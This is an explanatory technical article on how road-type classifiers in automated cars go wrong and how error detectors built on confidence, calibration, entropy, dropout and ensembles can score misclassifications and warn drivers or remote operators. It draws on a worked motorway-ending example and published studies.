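# Detecting the errors of road-type classifiers in automated cars and warning the operator

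## What a road-type classifier does and who is warned when it fails

A road-type classifier is a neural network, a program trained on labelled examples, that assigns each image from a car's front camera to one of a fixed set of road types, such as motorway, city street or rural road. An automated car can use this classification to decide whether to allow automation, how fast to drive and how to interpret the lanes. Because the classifier is sometimes wrong, engineers can run a second program alongside it, called an error detector, to score how likely the current classification is to be wrong. When the score is high enough, the car alerts a person or takes a precaution itself.

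Suppose a motorway ends at a junction with traffic lights. An automated car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) passes the end-of-motorway sign 400 metres before the lights. From the sign onwards the correct class is "urban road", but the classifier still outputs "motorway" because the road has kept its lanes, barrier and wide shoulder. A queue of stopped cars reaches back 100 metres from the lights, so the car has 300 metres, or ten seconds, between the sign and the last car in the queue. Other equipment, such as radar-based emergency braking, may still respond to the queue, but any software that relies on the road type will hold motorway speed and leave the automation on.

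### From camera image to one class

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The layers of the network turn this grid into a single raw score for every class on the list. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the raw scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

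Where the motorway ends, the scores might be 3.2 for motorway, 2.1 for urban road and 0.4 for rural road, which the formula converts to probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The software picks the largest and passes on only the label "motorway". It discards the 0.24 for urban road, a hint that the label might be wrong, unless an error detector uses it.

The network's confidence is the probability of the winning class. It is easy to read too much into this number because the formula makes the probabilities add up to one whatever the image contains. Even for a picture of a ferry deck, the probability is divided among motorway, urban road and rural road. The formula also does not guarantee that the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers with a confidence of 0.72 are right 72 per cent of the time.

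A single label is often not enough to describe a scene. In *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 31,835 driving images with seven attributes, among them road function, intersection type and the presence of a work zone. The classes within an attribute are mutually exclusive, so a road cannot be both an interstate and a local road, but classes from different attributes can appear in any combination. A network of this kind produces a separate list of probabilities for each attribute, so it can be right about one and wrong about another in the same image.

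Some newer systems work without a purpose-built classifier. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four general vision-language models, which take a picture together with written instructions, without training them specially for the task. They gave the models road images and asked them to pick labels from a list of 232 road and weather concepts. The models return text labels, without the ready-made list of class probabilities that many error detectors need.

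### What "road type" means

"Road type" has at least three meanings in the literature, and results for one may not hold for another. Road function is the road's place in the network, such as motorway, main urban road, residential street or country road. Layout is the shape of the road at a given point, such as a junction, a roundabout, a tunnel or a stretch of roadworks. Surface is the material under the tyres. *Classification Method of Road Surface Condition and Type with LiDAR* (2023), for example, uses "road type" for asphalt, cement, gravel and sand, which a laser scanner has to tell apart at speeds below 50 km/h. Surface affects braking distance, but a surface classifier could be right all the way to the traffic lights in the example, because the errors there concern function and layout.

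It is useful to separate a road's function from its layout, as *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does. It takes its road types from the public map OpenStreetMap and records the layout under separate tags. Most motorway driving is tagged "straight", while the bend just after an exit is often "curved" and has a safe speed below the limit on the straight road before it. At the end of the motorway, the function changes at the sign and the layout changes at the junction 400 metres later. A classifier that identifies only function could be formally correct until the sign and still give no indication of the lights beyond it.

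Li and colleagues point out that there is no agreed list of classes. The choice of list limits what a car can infer, as *Enhanced free space detection in multiple lanes based on single CNN* (2019) shows with images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. The researchers inspected several hundred images, and every road labelled "highway" was one-way with several lanes. They therefore proposed that a car may use the neighbouring lanes on a "highway" but should keep to its own lane on a "residential" street. The label "city street" covered both two-way streets and streets with several lanes in one direction, so even with a perfect classifier, the label would not have shown whether the car could use the neighbouring lanes.

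### Where automation may run, and who must act

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including road type, speed and weather, for which engineers designed a driving system. A French government framework, DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), lists intersections, tunnels, work areas and visibility among the conditions to describe. It also includes the road's administrative type, but as a proxy for the traffic usually found there. "Motorway", for example, implies no crossing traffic and no pedestrians, an assumption that fails where there are traffic lights.

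Regulators are starting to require such descriptions. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley, the draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe their system's domain, including road type and speed limits. Governments can still object to a parallel regulation under an older treaty. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to do so, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

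Ünal and colleagues write that a system outside its domain should refuse to engage or, if it is already driving, promptly start a safe fallback. This requires the car to recognise where its domain ends, and DGITM makes it a principle that the system must be able to measure and observe those limits in real conditions. DGITM also concedes that recognising them reliably assumes that perception is working normally, which fog, rain or a fault can prevent. If the car relies on the classifier to detect the end of the motorway, a classifier error also keeps it from detecting that it has left its domain, however that domain is defined. Detecting the departure then requires something other than the classifier's final answer.

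Who must act when the classifier fails depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the usual scale, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so one car may run at Level 3 on the motorway and at Level 2 in town.

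At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible, according to Bocharov's (2021) presentation on driver-assistance rules. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. An alarm about the road type helps the driver, who is still responsible if no alarm sounds.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while a "fallback-ready user" stays available. *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), from the EU-funded project FAME, describes a case similar to a motorway ending. A feature built for congested motorways encounters emergency workers who are directing traffic down an exit. It issues a request to intervene, and the user becomes the driver. The user may have little time to take over. *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, gives the time as "at least a few seconds".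 According to DGITM's summary, French traffic law requires the system to request a takeover before its operating conditions end if it can forecast that they will. If the classifier keeps reporting "motorway", the system has no basis for such a forecast.

At Level 4 and above, nobody has to take over, and the car must bring itself to safety. Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* notes that occupants may still receive some alerts at Level 4.

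The person warned may also be a safety driver or a remote worker. A safety driver sits in a test car, normally at the controls, and can take over. A remote worker may be a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, or a remote assistant, who only supplies information or advice while the car continues to drive. An alarm ten seconds before the car reaches a queue of traffic is of little use to a remote assistant, who cannot brake, unless the car slows down by itself. The online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* sets out these distinctions and shows that the terms are not yet settled. In Florida, the "operator" of a self-driving car under traffic law is the automated system, while in Switzerland it is a human who supervises remotely. SAE allows the fallback user to be outside the vehicle, but the new UN text requires that person to be inside. For designing warnings, the useful meaning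 of "operator" is the human who must step in, whether that is the driver, the safety driver or a remote worker.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

The classifier in the example could be wrong for quite different reasons, and a detector that catches errors with one cause may be useless for errors with another.

The image may be ambiguous even though it resembles the training data. The last stretch before the lights looks like thousands of motorway images, and from 300 metres away the junction fills only a few pixels. Li and colleagues found that three-way and four-way junctions are more noticeable when a car is entering them than when it is approaching, so they searched the video archives for "entering" when they collected their images. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably also gives a network few examples of the distant view, the view that matters for braking.

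A classifier may be given an image of an unfamiliar road, such as a motorway that ends in a kind of junction its training images never contained. Such an image is called out-of-distribution. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Guerin and others to stress that a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. Their framework therefore separates three checks: whether the system is inside its operational design domain, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether this particular network is likely to fail on it. Their experiment is on detecting runways from a landing aircraft. The distinction also applies to roads, but any detection rates measured on runways may not.

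The camera may also have no usable view because of dirt on the lens, low sun or dust. For some farm-road recordings in the dataset *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a second car drove ahead to raise a dust cloud. The dust hid part of the camera image and part of the laser scanner's returns, so a second sensor cannot always provide an independent check on the camera.

The distinction between an unfamiliar road and a degraded image is not sharp. Dario and colleagues count changes in weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as one kind of departure from the training data. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman distinguish sensor faults from novel inputs in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey of error detection for the networks in automated cars. This distinction is useful for warnings because an unusual junction may mislead only the road-type classifier,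 while a dirty lens is likely to impair lane detection as well, leaving the driver with more to take over.

### Measuring an error detector

An error detector can raise an alarm when the classifier's output is correct (a false alarm) or raise no alarm when the output is wrong (a missed error). The following invented counts describe 200 seconds of driving at five images a second, in which the classifier is wrong only during the ten seconds at the end of the motorway.

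| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 40 | 10 (missed errors) | 50 |
| Classifier right | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 80 per cent of the errors and raises an alarm on 10 per cent of the correct outputs. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about three in ten, indicate a real error, because correct outputs far outnumber errors.

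These figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The usual measure that does not depend on a threshold is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. Suppose two errors have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every error above every correct output has an AUROC of 1.

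The table and the AUROC contain no information about time. The counts are the same whether the ten missed errors are the first ten images after the sign or the last ten. If they are the first ten, the alarm comes two seconds late, 240 metres from the queue, but if they are the last ten, it comes at the sign, 300 metres from the queue.

The two cases differ in lead time, the time between the alarm and the moment the failure would cause harm, which is eight seconds in one case and ten in the other. The driver cannot spend all of it reacting, because firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres to stop the car from this speed. With the later alarm, which gives eight seconds, that leaves 165 metres, or 5.5 seconds, for the takeover time, which runs from the warning to the first movement of the wheel or the brake.

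### From image to human response

Yatbaz and colleagues describe a monitor that runs beside the perception network and reads the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate values, its final output or some combination of these. When the monitor detects a fault, it issues an alert, which can hand control to a human at Level 3 or trigger a manoeuvre to a safe state at Level 4. At Level 3, the network makes a prediction from the image, the monitor gives that prediction an error score, a high enough score raises an alarm, and the driver responds. Any of these steps can fail where the motorway ends. The distant junction may be too small in the image, the score may stay low because the road looks ordinary, the threshold may be too high, or the driver may need six seconds to respond when only five and a half remain.

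## Which roads are confused and how the mistake reaches the steering and brakes

A road-type classifier makes some mistakes far more often than others, and the most frequent are not necessarily the most dangerous. A car that mistakes a rural road for an urban one may only slow down, but one that mistakes the street after a motorway for more motorway can approach traffic lights at 108 km/h. Which roads a network confuses depends largely on its training images and labels, and the rest of the driving software determines how the car responds to the mistake.

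### How a network learns its road types

Engineers train a classifier by running it on labelled images and adjusting its weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. Li and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers. For each image it equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example of the motorway that ends at traffic lights, the correct class, "urban road", had a probability of 0.24, which gives a loss of 1.43. A probability of 0.72 would have given 0.33. With "urban road" at 0.24, the loss is the same whether the network outputs "motorway" or "rural road", so ordinary training does nothing in particular to prevent the more dangerous mistake.

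Labels come from people, maps or search terms. Li and colleagues collected road-function images by searching YouTube with phrases such as "road function" and keeping every fifth frame of the videos. This gave 5,740 images in four American classes: interstate, arterial (a main through road), collector (a road linking local streets to arterials) and local road. Their annotators later added road-function labels to images from other sources, but were not always confident in them. Training skipped the uncertain labels, so the network learned nothing about road function from some of the most ambiguous roads.

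Many researchers use BDD100K instead. According to *Backbone Matters* (2026), it holds 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions. Its scene labels include highway, city street, residential area and tunnel, whereas *Boreas Road Trip* counts its tunnel route among the highway routes. A network trained on one set of labels can therefore score badly on the other even when it recognizes the road correctly.

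### Accuracy and how the tests produce it

*Towards Road Type Classification with Occupancy Grids* (Seeger, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes an early classifier that used occupancy grids instead of camera images. An occupancy grid is a map of the car's surroundings seen from above, in which each cell, here 10 centimetres wide, holds the probability that something solid occupies it. The grids were built from radar, laser scanner and stereo camera measurements taken by a BMW test car. The classes were freeway, highway, parking area and urban road, with about 700 grids of each for training and 150 for testing. A support vector machine, an older technique that separates classes using features designed by hand, reached 94 per cent. AlexNet, a neural network, also reached 94 per cent when it had already been trained on ordinary photographs, but only 88 per cent when trained from scratch on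 the grids alone.

Each grid covers 100 by 100 metres, and the researchers kept one every 10 to 40 metres, so neighbouring grids overlap. If some neighbours went into the training set and others into the test set, the 94 per cent figure is too high. The same doubt applies to the 99.8 per cent that Li and colleagues report for road function when a network learns only that attribute. Taking every fifth frame from a video with 30 frames a second gives six nearly identical images for each second of driving.

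A harder test by Li and colleagues supports this suspicion. They trained one network on seven attributes, each with its own set of images, and it averaged 95.2 per cent when they tested each attribute on images from its own set. When they labelled a sample of the test images for all seven attributes and tested the network on those, the average fell to 67.9 per cent. The network had learned road function from YouTube frames, for instance, and now had to recognise it in images they had collected to show weather or junctions.

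Further training on up to 1,000 fully labelled images raised the average to 92.7 per cent, but Li and colleagues chose those images for their similarity to the test images. A manufacturer cannot do that for roads its customers have yet to drive on, so accuracy on a new road could be much lower.

On BDD100K's scene types, the same method reached 78.6 per cent, and four competing networks scored between 76.7 and 78.5. All five designs scored within two points of each other, so the images and labels probably limit performance more than the networks do.

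### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Unlike an accuracy figure, a confusion matrix shows which classes a network confuses. It has a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can output. Seeger and colleagues published one for each of their two best methods. The table gives the freeway and urban rows from both matrices, in per cent.

| True road | Classifier | Output: freeway | Output: highway | Output: parking area | Output: urban |
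|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | AlexNet | 98.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Freeway | Support vector machine | 94.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Urban | AlexNet | 4.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 83.5 |
| Urban | Support vector machine | 0 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 92.6 |

The support vector machine and AlexNet are both 94 per cent accurate overall, but the support vector machine sometimes classifies a freeway as an urban road, while AlexNet sometimes does the reverse. Seeger and colleagues define a freeway as a road with a barrier against oncoming traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. AlexNet's error is more dangerous for a system that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways.

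The accuracy figure becomes even more misleading when the car spends most of its time on one kind of road. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 grids come from freeways and 50 from urban roads. At the rates in the table, AlexNet classifies about 973 correctly and the support vector machine about 939. AlexNet now looks better by more than three percentage points, although it mistakes two of the 50 urban roads for freeways and the support vector machine mistakes none. A program that always output "freeway" would also beat the support vector machine, with an accuracy of 95 per cent.

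These rates are based on few cases. AlexNet's 4 per cent corresponds to six or seven grids, and finding no such error among about 150 urban grids is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent. A manufacturer needs thousands of urban test images, preferably from places that resemble motorways, to measure how often its classifier enables motorway automation in a town.

### Finding pairs of classes that a network confuses

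Engineers can look for risky pairs before a rare confusion turns up in a test. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, do this with the network's raw scores, the numbers that the softmax converts into probabilities. They run the trained network on its own training images and describe each class by two quantities: the mean of its scores, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the scores spread and how they vary together. The distance between classes 1 and 2 is

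d = (1/8) (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + (1/2) ln( |Σ| / √(|Σ₁| |Σ₂|) ),

where Σ without a number is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂, and the vertical bars stand for the determinant. The first term grows as the means move apart relative to the spread, and the second grows as the two spreads become less alike. With a single score, means of 2 and 5 and a variance of 1 in both classes, d is 9/8, or about 1.13. If the variance rises to 4, the classes overlap more and d falls to 0.28.

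Agarwal and colleagues then divide each distance by the largest one and subtract the result from 1. A value near 1 means the network barely separates that pair. They tried the method on 43 German traffic signs, with 1,806 possible confusions, and labelled the top quarter high-risk. The network made 388 errors on 10,000 test images. Of these, 284 fell in the high-risk quarter, 103 in the middle half and one in the lowest quarter.

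The most likely sign confusions were also the hardest to catch. Agarwal and colleagues added networks that separately classified a sign's shape, colour and meaning, and withheld the answer whenever these disagreed with the first network. This stopped 97 of the 103 errors in the middle group but only 225 of the 284 in the high-risk group. If the same is true of road types, a second classifier will help least with the roads that most resemble each other.

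The method gives the same distance from "urban road" to "motorway" as from "motorway" to "urban road", so it cannot be used to show that AlexNet and the support vector machine differ in the direction of their errors. The ranking is also relative. Three road types give only three distances, and the most distant pair gets a risk of zero by definition, even if all three classes overlap badly. The scores come from training images, so a type of junction missing from those images does not affect them.

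### Vision-language models as road classifiers

*Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) compares nine vision-language models with two ResNets, conventional image classifiers trained on BDD100K. It reports accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for one class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers for that class that are right and R is the share of the class's images that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so tunnels count as much as city streets.

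On road environment, the ResNets reached an accuracy of 81 per cent and an F1 of 44 per cent, while the vision-language models reached at best 65 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 78 per cent. But the published table probably has its accuracy columns for road environment and weather swapped. Across the nine models, the accuracy printed for road environment rises and falls with the F1 printed for weather. Li and colleagues also list a ResNet at 77.7 per cent on BDD100K's road scenes and 80.6 on its weather, close to the reverse of the 81.1 and 77.1 in Rivera and colleagues' table. With the columns exchanged, the ResNets lead in road accuracy by only two points, 77 to 75. Their F1 is still much lower because most BDD100K images show a few common environments, and a network can score well on those while missing many of the rare ones.

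Processing time is another obstacle. The models that Rivera and colleagues timed took between 0.4 and 15 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 13 metres in the shorter time and 450 metres in the longer, which is more than the distance from the end-of-motorway sign to the lights. Rivera and colleagues wanted the models for sorting recorded data, where such delays matter little.

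Models have more trouble telling a main road from the service road beside it. In large Chinese cities, the main carriageway often has a service road alongside it, with shops and pedestrians. *RoadBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of the two a car was on, using equal numbers of photographs from each. The labels came from a map company's database, and five experts removed ambiguous cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 74.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 68.5 per cent, while random guesses scored 45.8 per cent. Three small models that the researchers fine-tuned for the benchmark's tasks reached 80 to 83 per cent. Newer general models may do better than those tested, which date from 2025. *RoadBench* reports only accuracy for this task, so it is unclear whether the models more often mistake the service road for the main road, which would be the worse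 error because of the pedestrians.

The best model Ünal and colleagues tested named the correct road or weather concept in 73 per cent of the images. The researchers consider this too low for deciding on board whether a car is within its operational design domain. They recommend using the models to check routes in advance, when a person can correct the errors.

### From the wrong class to the controls

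A wrong road type does more damage when later decisions depend on it. Ünal and colleagues tested such a chain of decisions in the language model GPT-4o, not in a car. They asked the model to identify the type of street, then look only for features that fit it. It named the correct feature in 22 per cent of the images, compared with 40 per cent when it chose from one long list. The researchers attribute the drop to early mistakes that carry over into later answers. However, the two-step instructions were also much shorter, at about 370 tokens compared with 1,370, so wrong street types may not explain the whole drop.

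In a car whose software works in stages, the road type can first affect **permission to engage**, which is the best-documented link. Ünal and colleagues note that Germany and many other markets require a system to stay within its design domain. A classifier can miss a departure from that domain, or report a false one and trigger an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic. Seeger and colleagues, who are BMW engineers, name switching assistance functions on and off as a use for their classifier. These requirements and design intentions do not show how any car on sale makes the decision. If a car takes its permission from a stored map, a camera error alone would not unlock automation.

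The next link, to the **speed limit**, is plausible but less well documented. Li and colleagues point out that each road type has its own range of speed limits, so software could infer the limit from the class when it has no readable sign or map entry. If the class changed to "urban road" at the end-of-motorway sign, the car could slow gently to 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, over 177 metres, leaving 123 metres to the queue. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes 16 metres, compared with 75 from motorway speed. If the class stays at "motorway", the car loses all of that margin.

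The opposite mistake can also be dangerous. Li and colleagues show an interstate with roadworks that their network took for a junction on a local road, probably because of an advertising banner and open construction ground beside the carriageway. After the extra training, the network still misclassified the road, this time as an arterial. If a car responded by slowing gently to 50 km/h, a vehicle two seconds behind would close the gap in just under eight seconds unless its driver reacted. The danger depends heavily on how long the error lasts. At five images a second, a wrong class in a single image would last a fifth of a second and change the car's speed by only 0.4 metres per second.

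Road type can also alter what the car detects. Seeger and colleagues suggest using it to tune perception and sensor fusion, and Li and colleagues propose that an animal detector could lower its threshold on rural roads at dusk. If the road type is wrong, such tuning can cause the car to miss a pedestrian. Suppose a faint shape is 100 times more likely to appear in an image if a pedestrian is there than if not. If one urban image in 50 contains a pedestrian, the probability that a pedestrian is there when the shape appears is about 67 per cent. If the software mistakes the street for a motorway, where the figure might be one in 10,000, it calculates a probability of 1 per cent and the detector may discard the shape. Both papers only propose this kind of tuning, so its effect on braking remains a plausible risk.

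For the **expected lane layout**, the evidence again comes from a research proposal, the rule described earlier that lets a car use neighbouring lanes on a "highway" because highways in BDD100K run one way. If a classifier gives that label to a two-way street, the rule lets the car use the oncoming lane. Other perception can contradict the label. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists road edges among the constraints on a car's position, and arrows and lane markings among those on its manoeuvres. But pictures are not always enough to tell a one-way street from a two-way one. In Rivera and colleagues' own set of 257 German scenes, the model that did best at this was right only 63 per cent of the time.

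The planner combines these assumptions into a **path**, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Controllers convert the path into a steering angle and throttle or brake commands. In a typical design, the controllers don't need the road type, so if the wrong class has led the planner to choose too high a speed or a position in the wrong lane, they follow that path accurately.

A wrong road type can affect steering even when the planned line is correct, because the car may take a bend too fast. Sideways acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the bend's radius. On an exit bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car at 50 km/h has a comfortable sideways acceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared. At 108 km/h it reaches 9, roughly the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. Braking can also come late. If the classifier mistakes a road with traffic lights for a motorway,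 the planned path includes no stop at the lights, so the car begins to brake only when another part of the system detects the queue. Lane detection and steering networks can also fail when the road type is right, so they need separate error detectors.

### Driving networks without a road type

An end-to-end driving network replaces most of these stages, turning camera images into a path or directly into steering and pedal commands. It can learn from recordings of human driving, with a loss that measures how far its path departs from the human's. This training doesn't require road-type labels, so the network may not output a road type. Some designs add outputs for lanes or other road users, which help with training and give engineers something to inspect.

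Information about the road type can still exist in the network's internal values, because people drive differently on motorways and in towns. Engineers can check by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the road type from those values. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, though the network may not use it when it plans the path. A failure at the end of the motorway would then appear only as a path that continues at 30 metres per second when a human driver would already be slowing, with no wrong label to identify it. If the driver braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the two paths would differ by 4 metres after two seconds and by 25 metres after five.

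Even if the driving network uses no road-type label, a manufacturer that limits the design domain to motorways still has to establish that the car is on one. It can use a map, a probe or a separate road-type classifier running beside the driving network. An error in a separate classifier can wrongly permit automation to continue, but it does not directly affect the path, and an error detector for that classifier will not detect errors in the path.

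## Estimating error from the classifier's own confidence

The simplest error detector for a road-type classifier uses the probabilities the classifier already computes and raises an alarm when the highest one is too low. More elaborate detectors run the classifier several times or add a second model trained to recognize which outputs tend to be wrong. Researchers have tried these methods on everyday photographs, medical images and street scenes, but no published study appears to have measured how well any of them catches the errors of a classifier that separates motorways from city streets. The closest tests concern road surfaces and the bends of a racing track.

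### Softmax confidence and temperature

Suppose a classifier gives an image raw scores of 2.0 for motorway, 1.0 for rural road and 0.1 for urban road. For motorway, the softmax gives

p(motorway) = exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0) + exp(0.1)) = 7.39 / 11.21 = 0.66.

The same calculation gives 0.24 for rural road and 0.10 for urban road. The confidence is 0.66, and a detector can use the remainder, 0.34, as its error score.

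If the classifier is calibrated, 34 per cent of such outputs are wrong. The real share is often higher because neural networks are on average overconfident, as *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out. Ordinary training encourages overconfidence because the loss, −ln p, keeps falling as p, the probability given to the correct class, approaches 1. Training therefore continues to push the scores apart on images that the network already classifies correctly.

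The most popular repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

With T = 2, the scores in the example become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a small set of labelled validation images, using the same loss function as in training, as *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes. If 100 validation images all produce the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and 50 of them show motorways, 30 rural roads and 20 urban roads, the average loss is 1.10 without scaling and 1.03 with T = 2. No other temperature would make it much lower. The confidence of 0.50 now matches the proportion of images that show motorways.

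Dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the highest score highest, so the output is still "motorway" and the accuracy stays the same. Where the motorway ends at traffic lights, T = 2 would lower the confidence in the wrong class from 0.72 to 0.55, but it would also lower the confidence for images that do show a motorway. An error detector has to score errors above correct outputs, and temperature scaling changes the ranking of images by confidence very little. With two classes the ranking cannot change, so the AUROC stays the same, but with three or more some images can swap places. For instance, an image with scores of 2.0, 1.4 and −5 has a confidence of 0.65, just below the 0.66 in the example above, but at T = 2 its confidence is 0.56 and the other image's is 0.50.

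Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. A low expected calibration error does not imply good error detection. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.80 has a calibration error of zero, yet its AUROC is 0.5 because its errors have the same score as its correct outputs.

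A single temperature also applies the same correction to every image. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling* found that a small number of images accounted for the overconfident outputs, and proposes predicting a separate temperature for each image. Those few images matter most to a driver because a confidence threshold misses the classifier's errors on them.

### Entropy, dropout and ensembles

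Entropy takes all the probabilities into account instead of only the highest:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With three classes the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. The example has an entropy of 0.85 before temperature scaling and 1.03 after it. Entropy can distinguish outputs that have the same confidence. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give 0.69, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04. The higher entropy does not necessarily mean an error is more likely, since in a calibrated classifier both outputs are wrong half the time.

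Confidence and entropy come from a single run of the network, whereas Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles compare several predictions for the same image. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on a classifier for cars, pedestrians, traffic signs and other objects cut out of driving images.

Dropout was originally a training technique. It switches off a random selection of the network's units in each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off while the network is in use. In the version that Diet and colleagues used, the same image passes through the network 20 times, each time with different units off, and the software averages the 20 lists of probabilities. The spread between the lists indicates how much the prediction depends on particular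 units.

An ensemble consists of several complete networks of the same design. Diet and colleagues used five. Engineers train each network separately, starting from different random weights and showing it the images in a different order, then average their outputs when the car is driving.

Computing time grows with the number of runs. *RoadSaW* (Cordes, Reinders and colleagues, 2022), a study of road surfaces, reports a running time of 20.5 milliseconds for MobileNetV2, a small image network, on a Jetson TX1, a compact computer for vehicles and robots. Five such networks run one after another on this computer would take about 100 milliseconds, and 20 dropout runs about 410. A car at 30 metres per second would travel about 3 metres during the five network runs and 12 during the 20 dropout runs. At five images a second, the 20 runs would also take about twice as long as the interval between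 images.

Engineers can avoid most of the repeated computation by applying dropout only near the end of the network. The early layers, which extract the image's features and do most of the computing, then run once, and only the short final part runs repeatedly. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) does this in a classifier that rates how difficult a driving scene is for the car's perception. Diet and colleagues found that, of the variants that need little computation, a single dropout layer directly after feature extraction was best for classification, except on unusual objects, where dropout just before the output was more accurate.

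### When several networks disagree

Averaging the predictions of several networks hides whether the individual networks are uncertain or disagree with each other. Suppose that five networks each give a road a probability of 0.5 for motorway and 0.5 for urban road. In a second group of six networks, three give motorway a probability of 1 and three give urban road a probability of 1. Both groups have an average of 0.5 for each road type, with an entropy of 0.69, but only the networks in the second group disagree.

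The software measures the networks' disagreement by taking the entropy of their average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference, called the mutual information, is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the five undecided networks and 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for the six divided ones.

The distinction corresponds to two sources of error, for which Cordes and colleagues use the standard terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, such as noise in an image, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A distant junction that fills a few pixels could leave every network with low confidence, and more training images of distant junctions might not help much. The networks are more likely to disagree about a kind of junction missing from the training data, because nothing in training forced them to treat it the same way.

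A detector that used only disagreement would give the five undecided networks the lowest possible error score, even though half of their outputs would be wrong. The average is therefore the safer basis for raising an alarm. Disagreement is more useful to engineers deciding which images to collect next.

Neither quantity helps if all the networks make the same mistake. An ensemble's members usually learn from the same images, so if these show many motorways but few motorway endings, all five networks may give "motorway" a probability of 0.95 between the sign and the lights.

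### Direct tests on road surfaces and a racing car

*Camera-Based Road Snow Coverage Estimation* (Cordes and Broszio, 2023) came closest to testing an error detector on a road-type classifier. Its networks identify the surface, its wetness or its snow cover from a patch of road 3.6 metres square and 15 metres ahead of the vehicle. One network distinguishes fresh, packed and partial snow. Another distinguishes 15 classes: the same three kinds of snow, plus asphalt, concrete and cobblestones, with four levels of wetness for each material.

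The tests used deterministic uncertainty quantification, which needs only one run of the network. During training, the network learns a centroid, or typical point, for each class in the space of its internal features. The confidence for a new image is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the image's distance from the nearest centroid and σ sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the value in these tests, a distance of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.61 and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax outputs, the confidences for the different classes do not have to add up to one, so an image can receive a low value for every class. According to Cordes and colleagues, the method is about 25 per cent slower than an ordinary classifier.

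The table combines the results with those for two versions of the earlier RoadSaW dataset. In the original version of this method, the AUROC on familiar images measures how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong, and the road figures presumably measure this too.

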